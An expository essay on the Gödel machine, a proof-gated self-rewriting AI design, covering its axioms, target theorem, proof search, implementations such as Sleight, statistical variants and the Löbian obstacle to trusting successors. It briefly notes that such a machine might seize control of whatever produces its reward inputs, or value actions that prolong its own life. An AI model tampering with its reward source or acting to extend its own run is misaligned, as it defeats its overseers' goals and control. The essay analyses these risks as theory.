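A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that approves rewrites, but it must first prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber published the design in 2003 and was still revising it in 2006. His earlier success-story algorithm could judge a change only after making it, whereas a proof can show in advance that a change is worthwhile, provided its axioms are true. Nobody seems to have run a complete Gödel machine, so the case for it rests on mathematics.

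### State, solver and searcher

The machine runs for T time steps, called cycles, and may not know T in advance. Everything in its memory at cycle t forms one string of bits, the state s(t). The world outside has its own state, Env(t). In each cycle the hardware carries out one elementary operation, which produces the next state:

s(t) = F(s(t − 1), Env(t − 1))

The function F is built into the hardware. Four parts of the state have names:

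| Variable | Contents |
|---|---|
| time | The number of the current cycle, which the hardware increases by itself |
| x | Inputs from the environment, including rewards |
| y | Outputs, such as control signals for a robot |
| p | The software |

The initial software, p(1), consists of two programs that share the processor. The problem solver, e(1), interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for a program, called switchprog, and a proof that running it would be beneficial. If it finds both in time, the machine runs switchprog, which can overwrite the solver, the searcher or all of p.

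The utility function defines what counts as beneficial. Schmidhuber's main example is the expected total reward for the rest of the machine's life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here r is the reward in each cycle, and E_μ is the average under μ, the probability distribution that governs the environment's responses. The machine may not know μ, but its axioms specify a set M of distributions that includes μ. T can depend on what the machine does, so an action that prolongs its life may be worthwhile.

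A designer can substitute other goals. For example, to have the machine find a short route through a network by a deadline, the designer can give it a single reward at time T, equal to 1 divided by the length of the best route so far. Other utility functions could measure worst-case reward or reward per unit of time.

### Axioms for the world and the machine

The proof searcher reasons from axioms stored in p(1). They fall into six groups:

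| Group | What the axioms describe | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the state | The number in bits 1 to 64 goes up by 1 each cycle, unless it overflows or bit 65 signals a jump |
| Reward | The value of inputs and the cost of actions | An input of 11 in bits 17 and 18 adds 3 to the total reward |
| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | The environment follows one of the distributions in M |
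| Uncertainty and strings | Arithmetic, probability and the handling of text | The ordinary laws of probability |
| Initial state | What the memory contained at the start | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 at cycle 1 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for u |

The hardware and initial-state axioms give the Gödel machine a far more complete self-model than EURISKO, which had descriptions of only about half of its own functions. A Gödel machine can look up every bit of its original code and, in principle, work out what that code will do with any series of inputs. The axioms can describe the code that contains them by the same kind of trick that lets a program print itself.

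### Six instructions for building a proof

The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques. A proof technique can read any part of the machine's state, and it has a scratch area for temporary results. It can affect the proof or switchprog only through six special instructions:

- **get-axiom(n)** adds the nth axiom to the proof.
- **apply-rule(k, m, n)** applies the kth rule of inference to theorems m and n in the proof and adds the result. If the rule does not fit those theorems, the machine stops the proof technique.
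- **delete-theorem(m)** removes theorem m to free memory. Later steps can no longer refer to it.
- **set-switchprog(m, n)** copies bits m to n of the scratch area into switchprog.
- **check()** tests whether the last theorem in the proof justifies running switchprog and, if so, prepares to run it.
- **state2theorem(m, n)** reads bits m to n of the machine's current state and adds what it finds as a theorem, labeled with the time.

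Suppose theorem 4 is "A" and theorem 5 is "if A, then B". If rule 1 is modus ponens, apply-rule(1, 4, 5) adds "B" to the proof. No instruction lets a proof technique write "B" there directly. EURISKO's H59, by contrast, could edit the records of other rules' discoveries and put its own name on them.

If the axioms are true and the rules of inference are valid, every theorem in the proof must be true, because valid rules produce only true results from true premises. Deleting a theorem cannot make another one false, and set-switchprog and check() add nothing to the proof. The remaining instruction, state2theorem, adds facts the machine has read from its own memory.

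A program can misread memory if the contents change while it reads them. The instruction pointer, for example, records which instruction the hardware is executing, so it changes many times while a program tries to read it. Before adding a theorem, state2theorem therefore checks whether reading the bits might change them, and does nothing if so. It also records when the contents were correct. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a program calls state2theorem at cycle 7,770,000 and obtains a theorem about cycle 7,775,555, because the check and the reading took 5,555 cycles.

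This instruction lets the machine reason from its experience as well as its axioms. It can use new inputs in a proof, or run a program and record the output as a theorem. Running the program is sometimes much quicker than deriving its output step by step.

### The target theorem

Before it can run switchprog, the machine must prove a target theorem of this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

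The switchbit is a single bit in the machine's state, initially 0. If it is 1, switchprog runs; otherwise p keeps running. The expression s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1) means the state at time t₁ with that bit set to 1 and everything else unchanged. The full formula means that switching at time t₁ has higher utility than not switching.

The time t₁ has to be slightly in the future, because checking the theorem and setting the switchbit both take time. If too little time is left, check() exits without setting the switchbit. Otherwise it sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and starts switchprog. Nothing else can set the switchbit or start switchprog.

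A running switchprog can overwrite everything except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as time and x. The success-story algorithm needed a permanently protected evaluator, but a Gödel machine's evaluator is part of p, so a rewrite that passes the current test can replace that test. Protecting x prevents switchprog from writing rewards into the machine's inputs. The machine might still gain control of whatever produces those inputs, much like the agents with a delusion box.

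### When a faster program is worth installing

Suppose that a machine has 1,000 cycles left. Its current code earns 1 unit of reward every 10 cycles. The searcher has found new code that would earn 1 unit every 8 cycles, but installing it takes 40 cycles, during which the machine earns nothing. Leaving aside anything the searcher might find later, the utilities are:

- keep the current code: 1,000/10 = 100
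- switch: (1,000 − 40)/8 = 120

Switching is better by 20 units. With only 150 cycles left, the current code would earn 15 units and the new code 110/8 = 13.75, so the machine should keep its current code. The two options earn the same amount at 200 cycles.

The time spent on the proof matters too. If the searcher takes 850 of the 1,000 cycles to prove that switching at the start would have been worthwhile, the proof comes too late to use. A new proof would have to cover the remaining 150 cycles, when switching is no longer worthwhile.

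The example has so far left out the hardest part of the target theorem. If the machine does not switch now, its searcher keeps running and may find something better. Suppose that it would find code that earns 1 unit every 5 cycles and also takes 40 cycles to install. The machine now has three options, whose values depend on how many more cycles of searching the discovery would take:

| Option | Better code 100 cycles away | Better code 500 cycles away |
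|---|---|---|
| Switch now and stop searching | 120 | 120 |
| Switch now and keep searching | 176.5 | 146.5 |
| Wait for the better code | 182 | 142 |

The machine should wait if the better code is only 100 cycles away. Switching now would gain 2.5 units in the meantime but lose 8 by delaying the better code by 40 cycles. The gain and loss are equal at 320 cycles, so if the better code is 500 cycles away, switching now is worthwhile as long as the new version keeps searching.

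A real machine could rarely calculate such figures, because they depend on what the proof searcher will find and when. But a proof only needs to establish which option is better. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile without estimating the total reward for either option.

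Some proofs about later rewrites may require the machine to rely on proofs that its future self has yet to find, and Löb's theorem limits how far it can justify doing so.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem applies to any utility function that a designer can express formally, and it assumes that the machine's formal system is consistent. If the machine changes itself by running a switchprog for which it has proved the target theorem, the change is globally optimal in the sense that starting that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one later.

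In the proof, the machine can either run the present switchprog or continue with p. Continuing with p includes the results of every alternative the searcher might later find and install. If waiting for one of those alternatives were better, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

The last step needs more than consistency, because consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. In the example with 1,000 cycles left, suppose an axiom gives the new code a rate of 1 unit every 8 cycles, but the true rate is 1 every 12. The machine would correctly derive a utility of 120 from its axioms, switch, and earn only 80. The theorem should therefore assume that the axioms are true, at least wherever the proof relies on them.

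"Globally optimal" is also relative to the utility function, the axioms, the machine's resources and its current proof searcher. A far better program may exist that this searcher would never find, or would find only after the machine's life had ended. The theorem guarantees only that switching is better than waiting for whatever else the searcher could find.

The guarantee also covers the later consequences of a rewrite. A bad rewrite might earn more for a while and then lead to a series of worse ones. The rewrite's utility would include those later losses, so the machine could not prove from true axioms that the rewrite was beneficial. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine does not need separate levels for learning, learning to learn, and so on, because a single proof takes all of them into account.

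For the same reason, the machine can't adopt a bogus utility function that gives huge rewards for nothing. It must evaluate the new function by its present one, as the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues does. It can still change its goals when the change is useful according to its present utility function.

Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version of the target theorem with ≥ in place of >. With this version, the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will do no harm. In the example, it could switch with exactly 200 cycles left, when the two programs would earn the same.

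The rewrites could be small or drastic. The machine might give the solver a larger share of the processor, add useful theorems to its axioms, or make the solver carry out experiments. A machine with a 100-year life might prove that it should spend 10 years building faster hardware. In an environment that rewards one simple action repeated forever, it might delete its proof searcher because searching would only waste time.

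Limited rewrites should usually be easier to justify than complete ones. Schmidhuber imagines a machine that will go hungry unless it reaches a shop before closing time in half an hour. It has no time to optimize the whole route, but it can prove that setting off now is better than staying at home, and leave the details for later.

### How the machine searches for proofs

Trying all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Schmidhuber instead proposes a form of Levin search over proof techniques, which are programs that generate proofs. A short technique can generate a very long proof, for example by applying the same rule thousands of times.

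The search assigns each proof technique w a probability P(w), such as 1/Kⁿ for a technique of n instructions when the language has K instructions. It works in phases i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase i, it runs every technique with a probability of at least 1/2ⁱ for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps, and clears the scratch area after each run.

This method takes at most a constant multiple of the time that the best technique would need by itself. The constant is roughly 1/P(w), which can be enormous. Suppose the language has 16 instructions, a technique of 10 instructions would produce the proof in 1,000 steps, and the machine performs a billion steps per second. The search could take up to 26 days. If the technique has 20 instructions, the limit rises to about 80 billion years.

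Computer scientists often describe running times in O() notation, which ignores constant factors. By that standard, both searches are as good as possible. The Gödel machine's utility function does count the time lost to constant factors, so switching to a faster search can raise the machine's utility, and it can make the switch if it finds the required proof.

If the first rewrite leaves the proof searcher in place, the searcher can also reuse the proof technique that worked. In a variant that Schmidhuber describes, the machine saves that technique and spends half of its next search on techniques that start with it. It spends the other half on fresh attempts, so a misleading first success cannot slow the search by much.

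### Hutter's fixed proof search

Marcus Hutter, who also devised the theoretical agent AIXI, had already combined problem solving with proof search. His algorithm HSEARCH, which he called the fastest for all well-defined problems, starts from a formal definition of a problem, such as finding the prime factors of a number. As Schmidhuber explains, it searches all proofs in order of size for programs that provably solve the problem for every input within a stated time. Meanwhile, it spends most of its time running whichever program has the shortest proven time limit for the current input.

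HSEARCH takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest program that provably solves the problem, plus a fixed time that depends on the problem but not on the input. The designer can make ε as small as they like. The fixed time becomes unimportant for large enough inputs, but for any input that people care about, it could be far longer than the rest of the calculation. Schmidhuber puts the typical hidden constants in such methods at well over 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

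HSEARCH cannot reduce this overhead because it cannot rewrite its proof searcher. It also has to find a program that works for every input, even when the user wants to factor only one number. A Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher and look for a proof about that one number.

Hutter's AIXI(t,l), a version of AIXI with limited computing time, applies a similar method to agents that collect rewards. Before acting, it examines every proof up to a chosen length L and selects the programs of at most l bits that are proven never to overestimate their own future reward. In each cycle, it runs every selected program for up to t steps and takes the action output by the program with the highest reward estimate. With l = 100, it might have to run as many as 10³⁰ programs per cycle.

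Schmidhuber suggests a simple case in which a Gödel machine could improve on AIXI(t,l). Suppose the machine uses AIXI(t,l) as its initial solver in an environment where the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly. AIXI(t,l) would first spend an immense amount of time examining proofs. Given suitable axioms, the Gödel machine could soon prove that it should stop examining them and start pressing the lever.

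Hutter's methods have the advantage that their guarantees hold from the start. The Global Optimality Theorem applies only to changes that a Gödel machine makes. If the machine never proves a target theorem, it keeps running its initial solver, e(1), however bad that solver is, and the Global Optimality Theorem remains true. Schmidhuber therefore suggests Hutter's algorithms as possible initial solvers, which would give the machine reasonable behavior in theory even if it never rewrote itself.

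### Improvements that the machine can't prove

Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some useful rewrites may have no proof of their usefulness in the machine's formal system. The machine has to ignore them, even with unlimited computing time. A designer could also construct an environment and a utility function for which the machine could never prove any target theorem.

Schmidhuber replies that people are no better off, since "humans cannot do much either" when no proof exists. This is only partly convincing. People often adopt a new method because it has done well in tests, without proving that it will keep doing well. His own success-story algorithm does the same. A Gödel machine can use test results as evidence, but only if its axioms allow it to derive a target theorem from them.

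Schmidhuber has a better answer to Rice's theorem, which rules out a general method for deciding how programs behave. The theorem is about programs that may receive infinitely many different inputs. A Gödel machine with a limited lifetime will encounter only a limited number of events, so it may be able to prove that a change is useful for the situations it can face. But even a finite number of cases can be far too many to check individually, since a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms.

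*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) extends limits of this kind from the behavior of one program to the relation between an agent and a proposed modification. It classes the Gödel machine as a "proof-carrying gate", a system that accepts a change only if it comes with a proof. If its axioms are true, such a gate can block every harmful change, but it also blocks improvements that lack a proof.

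Finding proofs is a separate problem. Critics pointed out that the theorem provers of the time needed human help with anything difficult. Schmidhuber answered that automated search was already contributing to important proofs, such as that of the four color theorem, and that ordinary provers did not use his proof techniques. Theorem provers are much stronger now, so this objection is somewhat weaker. But even a good prover needs a precise statement to prove, and a target theorem covers the entire future of the machine and its surroundings.

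### Proofs about an uncertain world

Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine can prove useful things about a world it doesn't fully understand, because its axioms include the laws of probability and its utility is an expected value. It only has to prove that a change is better on average, not that the change will succeed. He points out that machine learning researchers regularly prove theorems about methods for random environments.

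Those theorems depend on assumptions about the environment, and so would the machine's. Suppose that the new code in the earlier example earns 1 unit every 8 cycles in one possible environment and 1 every 12 in another. With 1,000 cycles left, switching would yield 120 units or 80, while the current code earns 100 in both. If the axioms say nothing about which environment is more likely, the machine can't prove that switching is better. If they give the favorable environment a probability of 90%, the expected utility is

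0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 80 = 116

and the machine should switch. Any probability above 50% would lead to the same decision. The machine can revise the probability as new inputs arrive, but it has to start from a figure that its designer supplied.

The designer can avoid choosing each figure by hand by using a general rule for assigning probabilities. Schmidhuber suggests his Speed Prior, which gives low probabilities to environments that would be hard to compute. The designer then assumes that the real world is fairly easy to compute. Broad assumptions like this are more likely to be true, but the machine may be able to prove less from them.

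Wrong assumptions can do more damage than weak ones. Suppose an axiom implies that the next input will be 1, but the input is 0. The instruction state2theorem can add this observation to the proof, which would then contain a contradiction. From that contradiction, the machine could "prove" that any rewrite was beneficial, including one that erased its memory. Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic predictions can avoid this problem. If the axioms give the input a 99% chance of being 1, a 0 is unlikely but doesn't contradict them.

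An electrical fault in the hardware could also flip a bit in the proof or in the switchbit, and the machine would then run a program it had not proved useful. Schmidhuber accepts that a realistic machine would need probabilistic axioms about its own hardware, so it would never treat a theorem as completely certain. These axioms would make its self-model more accurate but its proofs more complicated.

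### Turning the design into a program

Three years after the first version of the design, Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) that no practical implementation existed. He expected that building one would require a careful choice of axioms and proof searcher. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group in Switzerland, later took on that task.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2011), in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations*, found that parts of the original design were awkward to program. The utility formula adds up rewards over future cycles but does not show which instructions the machine will execute in those cycles. The target theorem mentions the switchbit without making clear how it connects to switchprog. The original design also left unclear where in the machine's state the programmer should store the environment model, the probabilities and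 the reward function.

They solved these problems with continuations. A continuation is a record of what a program is going to do next, such as "run A, then run B, then run C or D depending on the result of B". In simplified notation, the utility of running continuation c from state s is

u(s, c) = E[ r(s, env) + u(s′, c′) ]

Here env is the machine's model of the environment, and s′ and c′ are the state and continuation after the next instruction. The calculation adds the reward for the present state to the expected utility of what follows, and ends when there is nothing left to execute.

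The machine must use its current reward and utility functions throughout this calculation, even if a proposed rewrite would replace them. But it uses the updated environment model in each future state, because the program may learn more about the world as it runs.

The revised target theorem compares two continuations directly:

u(s, {wait until t, then run switchprog}) > u(s, {run the scheduler})

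The scheduler divides the processor's time between the solver and the searcher, so running it means continuing as before. This version specifies what each side of the comparison will execute.

A searcher could look for the theorem in two ways. It could propose a switchprog, such as one that applies a standard technique for speeding up programs, and then run both continuations on a copy of the machine's state until one proved better or time ran out. Or it could start from the axioms and derive theorems until one matched the target. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber also allow mixtures of the two, which is why they describe a family of implementations.

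One proposal is to add a searcher to existing problem solvers, which its proponents call "gödelizing". Until the first rewrite, the searcher might use half the processor's time without producing anything, but a computer twice as fast would make up for the loss. They warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function would be motivated to turn itself into a poor program.

### What Steunebrink built

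By 2011, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber had built a virtual machine (a program that imitates a computer) to run a language designed for self-inspection. They also described a simpler but slower method that uses an interpreter for Scheme, a relative of Lisp, written in Scheme itself. Running one such interpreter inside another lets a program inspect and change everything about its own execution. Their chapter in *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) develops this idea further.

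Steunebrink described the resulting system, Sleight, in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Sleight translates Scheme programs into its own code and runs them on a virtual machine. A program can read and change its own source code, its variables and the list of its function calls in progress. It can also inspect other running programs. A program can easily cripple itself, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

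Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave a program about 50 million chances per second to inspect itself. The inspected process pauses by default, but it can also keep running, which lets a program observe the changes that its own inspection causes.

Earlier systems of this type were often based on an imaginary, endless tower of interpreters, each running the one below. To change how it ran, a program would move up a level and edit the interpreter there. Sleight needs only one interpreter and keeps the states of the imaginary levels in a stack. It takes a state off the stack to go up a level and puts one on to go down. Steunebrink, quoted by Muehlhauser, calls this design a "reflective bungalow".

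Steunebrink considered self-inspection at any moment a solved problem, but the Gödel machine was still unfinished. He was working on a description of how Sleight executes code, written so that a program running on Sleight could reason about it. Löb's theorem remained a possible obstacle. Nobody knew how well existing theorem provers would work in a Gödel machine, since they are normally designed for facts that stay fixed while they run, and a Gödel machine's prover is part of the running system that the proof describes.

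He also doubted that anyone could simply program a Gödel machine, start it, and wait for it to become intelligent. He thought people might have to raise AI systems more like children, with tests and corrections along the way, and he was working on a different architecture with that in mind.

### Proof-based work since 2025

No one appears to have since run a complete Gödel machine and had it rewrite itself after proving a target theorem. Recent work keeps parts of the idea. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a formal program for language models that inspect and improve themselves, and argues that the program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and has the same guarantee of global optimality. The result concerns a theoretical design, and the guarantee still depends on a certified proof for each change.

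*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) applies self-modification to agents that write proofs for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. Lean can confirm that an agent's proof of a mathematical theorem is correct, but the agent would be a Gödel machine only if Lean also checked a proof that each change to the agent was worth making.

Other researchers have replaced the proofs with weaker evidence. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, relies on coding tests. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires a statistical certificate that a change improves the system's score on a specified measure, and separates the process that proposes changes from the tests that confirm them.

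A useless change will occasionally pass a test by luck, so repeated testing creates a danger that a single formal proof avoids. If a system tests 100 useless changes independently, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one, it has a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one. Wu and colleagues therefore limit the total risk over the series of changes. With a total limit of 5%, a system could allow a 2.5% risk on the first change and 1.25% on the second, then halve the risk for each later one. The risks would never add up to more than 5%, however many changes it tested.

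This limit holds only if the confirmation tests are statistically valid, and it applies only to the measure the designer chose. Stricter tests also take more resources and reject more real improvements. With the halving rule, the tenth change would have to pass a test with an error risk below 0.005%, so the system would need much stronger evidence for a late improvement than for an early one.

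## Can a reasoner trust a successor that reasons as it does?

When a Gödel machine installs a new version of itself, it usually can't predict every rewrite that the new version will make. It has to rely on the general claim that the new version will act only on proofs and that whatever it proves will be true. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove this claim about a system as strong as itself.

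Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying programs in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent "tiles" if it approves successors that share its key properties, which approve successors in turn, like a tile that repeats across a floor. The parent must do this without predicting each of the successor's actions, because a successor worth building will find good actions that its parent would have missed.

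### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes elementary arithmetic, and let P be any statement. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

In other words, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if it can already prove P. Suppose P is "0 = 1". Because 0 = 1 is false, proving "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T would then also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

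The derivation uses a sentence C that refers to itself, much as a quine does:

C: If T proves C, then P.

Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P". T can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that T proves C. Then T proves "if T proves C, then P", because that is what C states.
2. T can check any finished proof. So if T proves C, it also proves that it proves C.
3. From lines 1 and 2, T proves P.
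4. By the starting assumption, if T proves P, then P. So P holds.
5. Lines 1 to 4 show that if T proves C, then P. This is C itself, so T has now proved C.
6. T can check that proof and confirm that it proves C. With line 5, this gives P.

The argument uses nothing about P except the starting assumption, so P could be false or absurd.

Many standard logics of knowledge and belief follow the same rules, with "the agent believes" in place of "T proves". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of them become inconsistent once the agent can form sentences like C. One such logic includes the reasonable rule that an agent never believes a contradiction. The agent therefore believes "if I believe 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's argument it then believes that 0 = 1. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency.

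Löb's theorem can also create trust. Suppose two programs can read each other's code. Each would gain by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and otherwise betrays it. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The programs can prove this from their code, so by Löb's theorem they can prove P, and both cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a similar result for programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length.

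These programs need to trust a proof of only one statement, and proving that statement makes it true, but a parent has to trust every proof its successor might find.

### How the theorem blocks a successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents have a goal G and take an action b only after proving "if b, then G". Suppose that such an agent controls the gates of a dam, and G is that the reservoir never overflows. The agent is considering a successor that uses the same formal system T but searches for proofs faster. It could try to justify the successor like this:

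1. The successor will take an action b only if T proves "if b, then G".
2. For every action b, if T proves "if b, then G", then b really does lead to G.
3. So whatever the successor does, the reservoir won't overflow.

Line 1 follows from the successor's code, but T can't prove line 2 if T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem applies to each action separately, so if T could prove line 2, it would also prove "if b, then G" for every action b. Those actions might include jamming the gates shut during a flood, which a sound T can't prove is safe. The agent therefore has to reject the successor, even though the successor has the same standards and differs only in speed.

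If the successor handed over a finished proof, the parent could check it line by line and accept the result. Nik Weaver points out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) that approving one judgment like this is easier than affirming in advance every judgment another agent might make. Weaver also notes that the agent can't even affirm the soundness of its own reasoning before the change, so the difficulty doesn't come from anything new in the successor.

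### A chain that runs out

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory than its parent's. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds to T₀ the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust the proofs of one that uses T₆.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows how such an agent could approve a successor. The agent has a default action, called the fallback. A component called the suggester can propose a different action, but the agent takes it only if the suggester also supplies a proof that the new action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.

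Suppose the parent's fallback has an expected utility of 50, and the parent can prove that a successor would get 55 by always using its own fallback. The successor will depart from that fallback only if T₆ proves that the alternative is at least as good. Under the parent's axioms, everything T₆ proves is true, so the parent can conclude that the successor will get at least 55 and approve it without knowing what it will do.

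The successor can then approve an agent that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the current agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in the same way. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀₀ reaches the same point after a thousand rewrites. Mathematicians can define theories above the whole sequence, and an agent that started with one of these could decide at its first rewrite to allow any finite number of further rewrites. But each rewrite would still move it to a lower theory, and no such descent can go on forever.

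The method also works against self-improvement. A later agent may be faster and better at searching, but it must reject some proofs that its ancestors would have accepted.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that trusts its successors too easily can put off a task forever. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. It can press the button now, for a utility of 1, or do nothing and face the same choice in the next step. Pressing is the fallback. The suggester proposes waiting, with this argument:

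1. If the agent waits, its next version will either press the button or wait.
2. If the next version presses, the utility is 1.
3. If it waits, it must have proved that waiting has a utility of at least 1. Its proofs are true, so the utility is again 1.
4. Waiting is therefore at least as good as pressing.

The agent waits, and every later version finds the same argument and waits too. No version presses the button, so the utility is 0.

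Line 3 assumes that a theory can trust another of equal strength. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that line about itself, so an agent that relies on ZFC defaults to pressing the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC avoids the procrastination paradox. Any method that removes the obstacle must not bring back the paradox.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an endless sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is sound. The theories are consistent, but Fallenstein (2013) points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that they are unsound. Such a theory can prove that a button will eventually be pressed when it never will be. No observation would contradict the theorem, because after any number of steps the button could still be pressed.

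### What this means for the Gödel machine

A Gödel machine is much like the agent in Fallenstein and Soares's model. Its proof searcher serves as the suggester, and its fallback is to keep running as a Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the machine has trouble with both sides of the comparison in its target theorem.

The value of switching to another Gödel machine with the same axioms depends on that machine's later rewrites, which will be good only if the theorems behind them are true. The present machine can't prove that those theorems will be true. It could switch to a version with weaker axioms, but then its chain of rewrites would eventually end.

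The second argument concerns the value of carrying on with the current program. The machine can't prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, its proof searcher could "prove" anything and might, by luck, install the best possible program. Fallenstein and Soares say that because the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. Unlike the first argument, this one applies even to a rewrite that removes the proof searcher.

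The best reply is that a target theorem concerns one particular rewrite, and the machine may be able to prove it from facts about that rewrite alone. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment that rewards only pressing a lever. Suppose the machine has 1,000 cycles left and can earn at most 1 unit per cycle. A new program would take one cycle to install and then press the lever for the remaining 999. If the machine doesn't switch, its present code will spend at least the next 10 cycles searching for proofs, so it can earn no more than 990 units. The machine can therefore prove, without trusting any future proof, that it should switch.

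This shows that Fallenstein and Soares's second argument has exceptions. The lever case works because the new program proves nothing and comes so close to the maximum reward. The reply is much weaker for a rewrite that speeds up the proof searcher, a kind of rewrite Schmidhuber suggested might be easy to justify. Finding proofs sooner is an advantage only if they lead to good rewrites. If the axioms were unsound, a faster searcher might reach a disastrous rewrite sooner.

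Schmidhuber's optimality theorem doesn't help here because it assumes the axioms are true. A designer could add an axiom that the original axioms are true, but the machine could not prove the resulting stronger system sound.

The machine's limited lifetime helps in principle, because it will never use a proof longer than some fixed length. For any particular limit, a consistent system can prove "if T proves P within this length, then P". It either finds such a proof, which establishes P, or checks every possible text up to that length and confirms that none proves P. But this search can be infeasible, since an alphabet of 16 symbols allows more than 10¹²⁰ texts of 100 symbols.

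A general argument covering every proof length would make all this checking unnecessary, but a bounded form of Löb's theorem limits when such an argument is possible. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* explains the theorem for a series of statements P(1), P(2), P(3) and so on. Suppose a system proves, for all large k at once, that if P(k) has a proof of length k or less, then P(k) is true. Then for every k beyond some point, P(k) has a proof that short. So a machine with a sound system can't use such an argument to endorse short proofs of statements that might be false.

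The obstacle does not invalidate the optimality theorem, but it undermines the hope that the machine could rewrite itself repeatedly while keeping the same axioms and leaving each new version free to find its own proofs. Weaver mentions restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite, but that would bring back the protected code that Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine to do without.

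Even if the machine could trust itself completely, it would still miss some useful changes. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes a candidate program that runs the machine's own approval test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it. No test that always gives an answer can be right about this program. The paper also shows that a test based on proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. A computer could list every change that has a proof by working through all possible proofs, but it could not list every real improvement, because confirming one may require showing that the old program would run forever without succeeding.

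Hibbard doubts that proofs deserve such a central role. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) he argues that an agent's proofs about the world depend on the prior probabilities it assumes, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Fallenstein and Soares accept that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but think it suits reasoning about a future version's source code. They also expect similar problems in systems that don't use proofs. The button argument supports this expectation, because it requires only that each version trust the next.

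### Endless chains with limited trust

Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein found an endless sequence of sound theories in which each can trust the next about certain kinds of claim. They start by numbering all possible texts. Call a number bad if its text is a proof in ZFC that leads to a contradiction. Each theory Sₙ then consists of ordinary arithmetic plus one axiom:

If n is not bad, then Sₙ₊₁ is consistent.

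Checking whether a particular number is bad is mechanical, so S₇, for example, can prove that 7 isn't bad and therefore that S₈ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, no number is bad, so each theory can prove the next one consistent and the sequence never ends. But none of the theories can prove that every step works, because that would mean proving that no number is bad, which amounts to proving that ZFC is consistent.

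If S₇ knows that S₈ is consistent, it can trust S₈ about claims that a single counterexample would refute, such as "the reservoir never overflows". Suppose the world is computable and the reservoir will overflow at step 500. S₈ could prove this by calculating the first 500 steps, so it could not also prove that the reservoir never overflows without contradicting itself. Fallenstein gives the example of an agent whose goal is to avoid destroying the world. The theories get weaker along the sequence, but from some point on they all have the same strength by a standard measure.

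However, the trust doesn't extend to goals with no deadline, such as getting the button pressed eventually, because no finite number of steps without a press can prove that the button will never be pressed. A deadline fixes this, because "someone presses the button within 100 steps" is either true or false by step 100.

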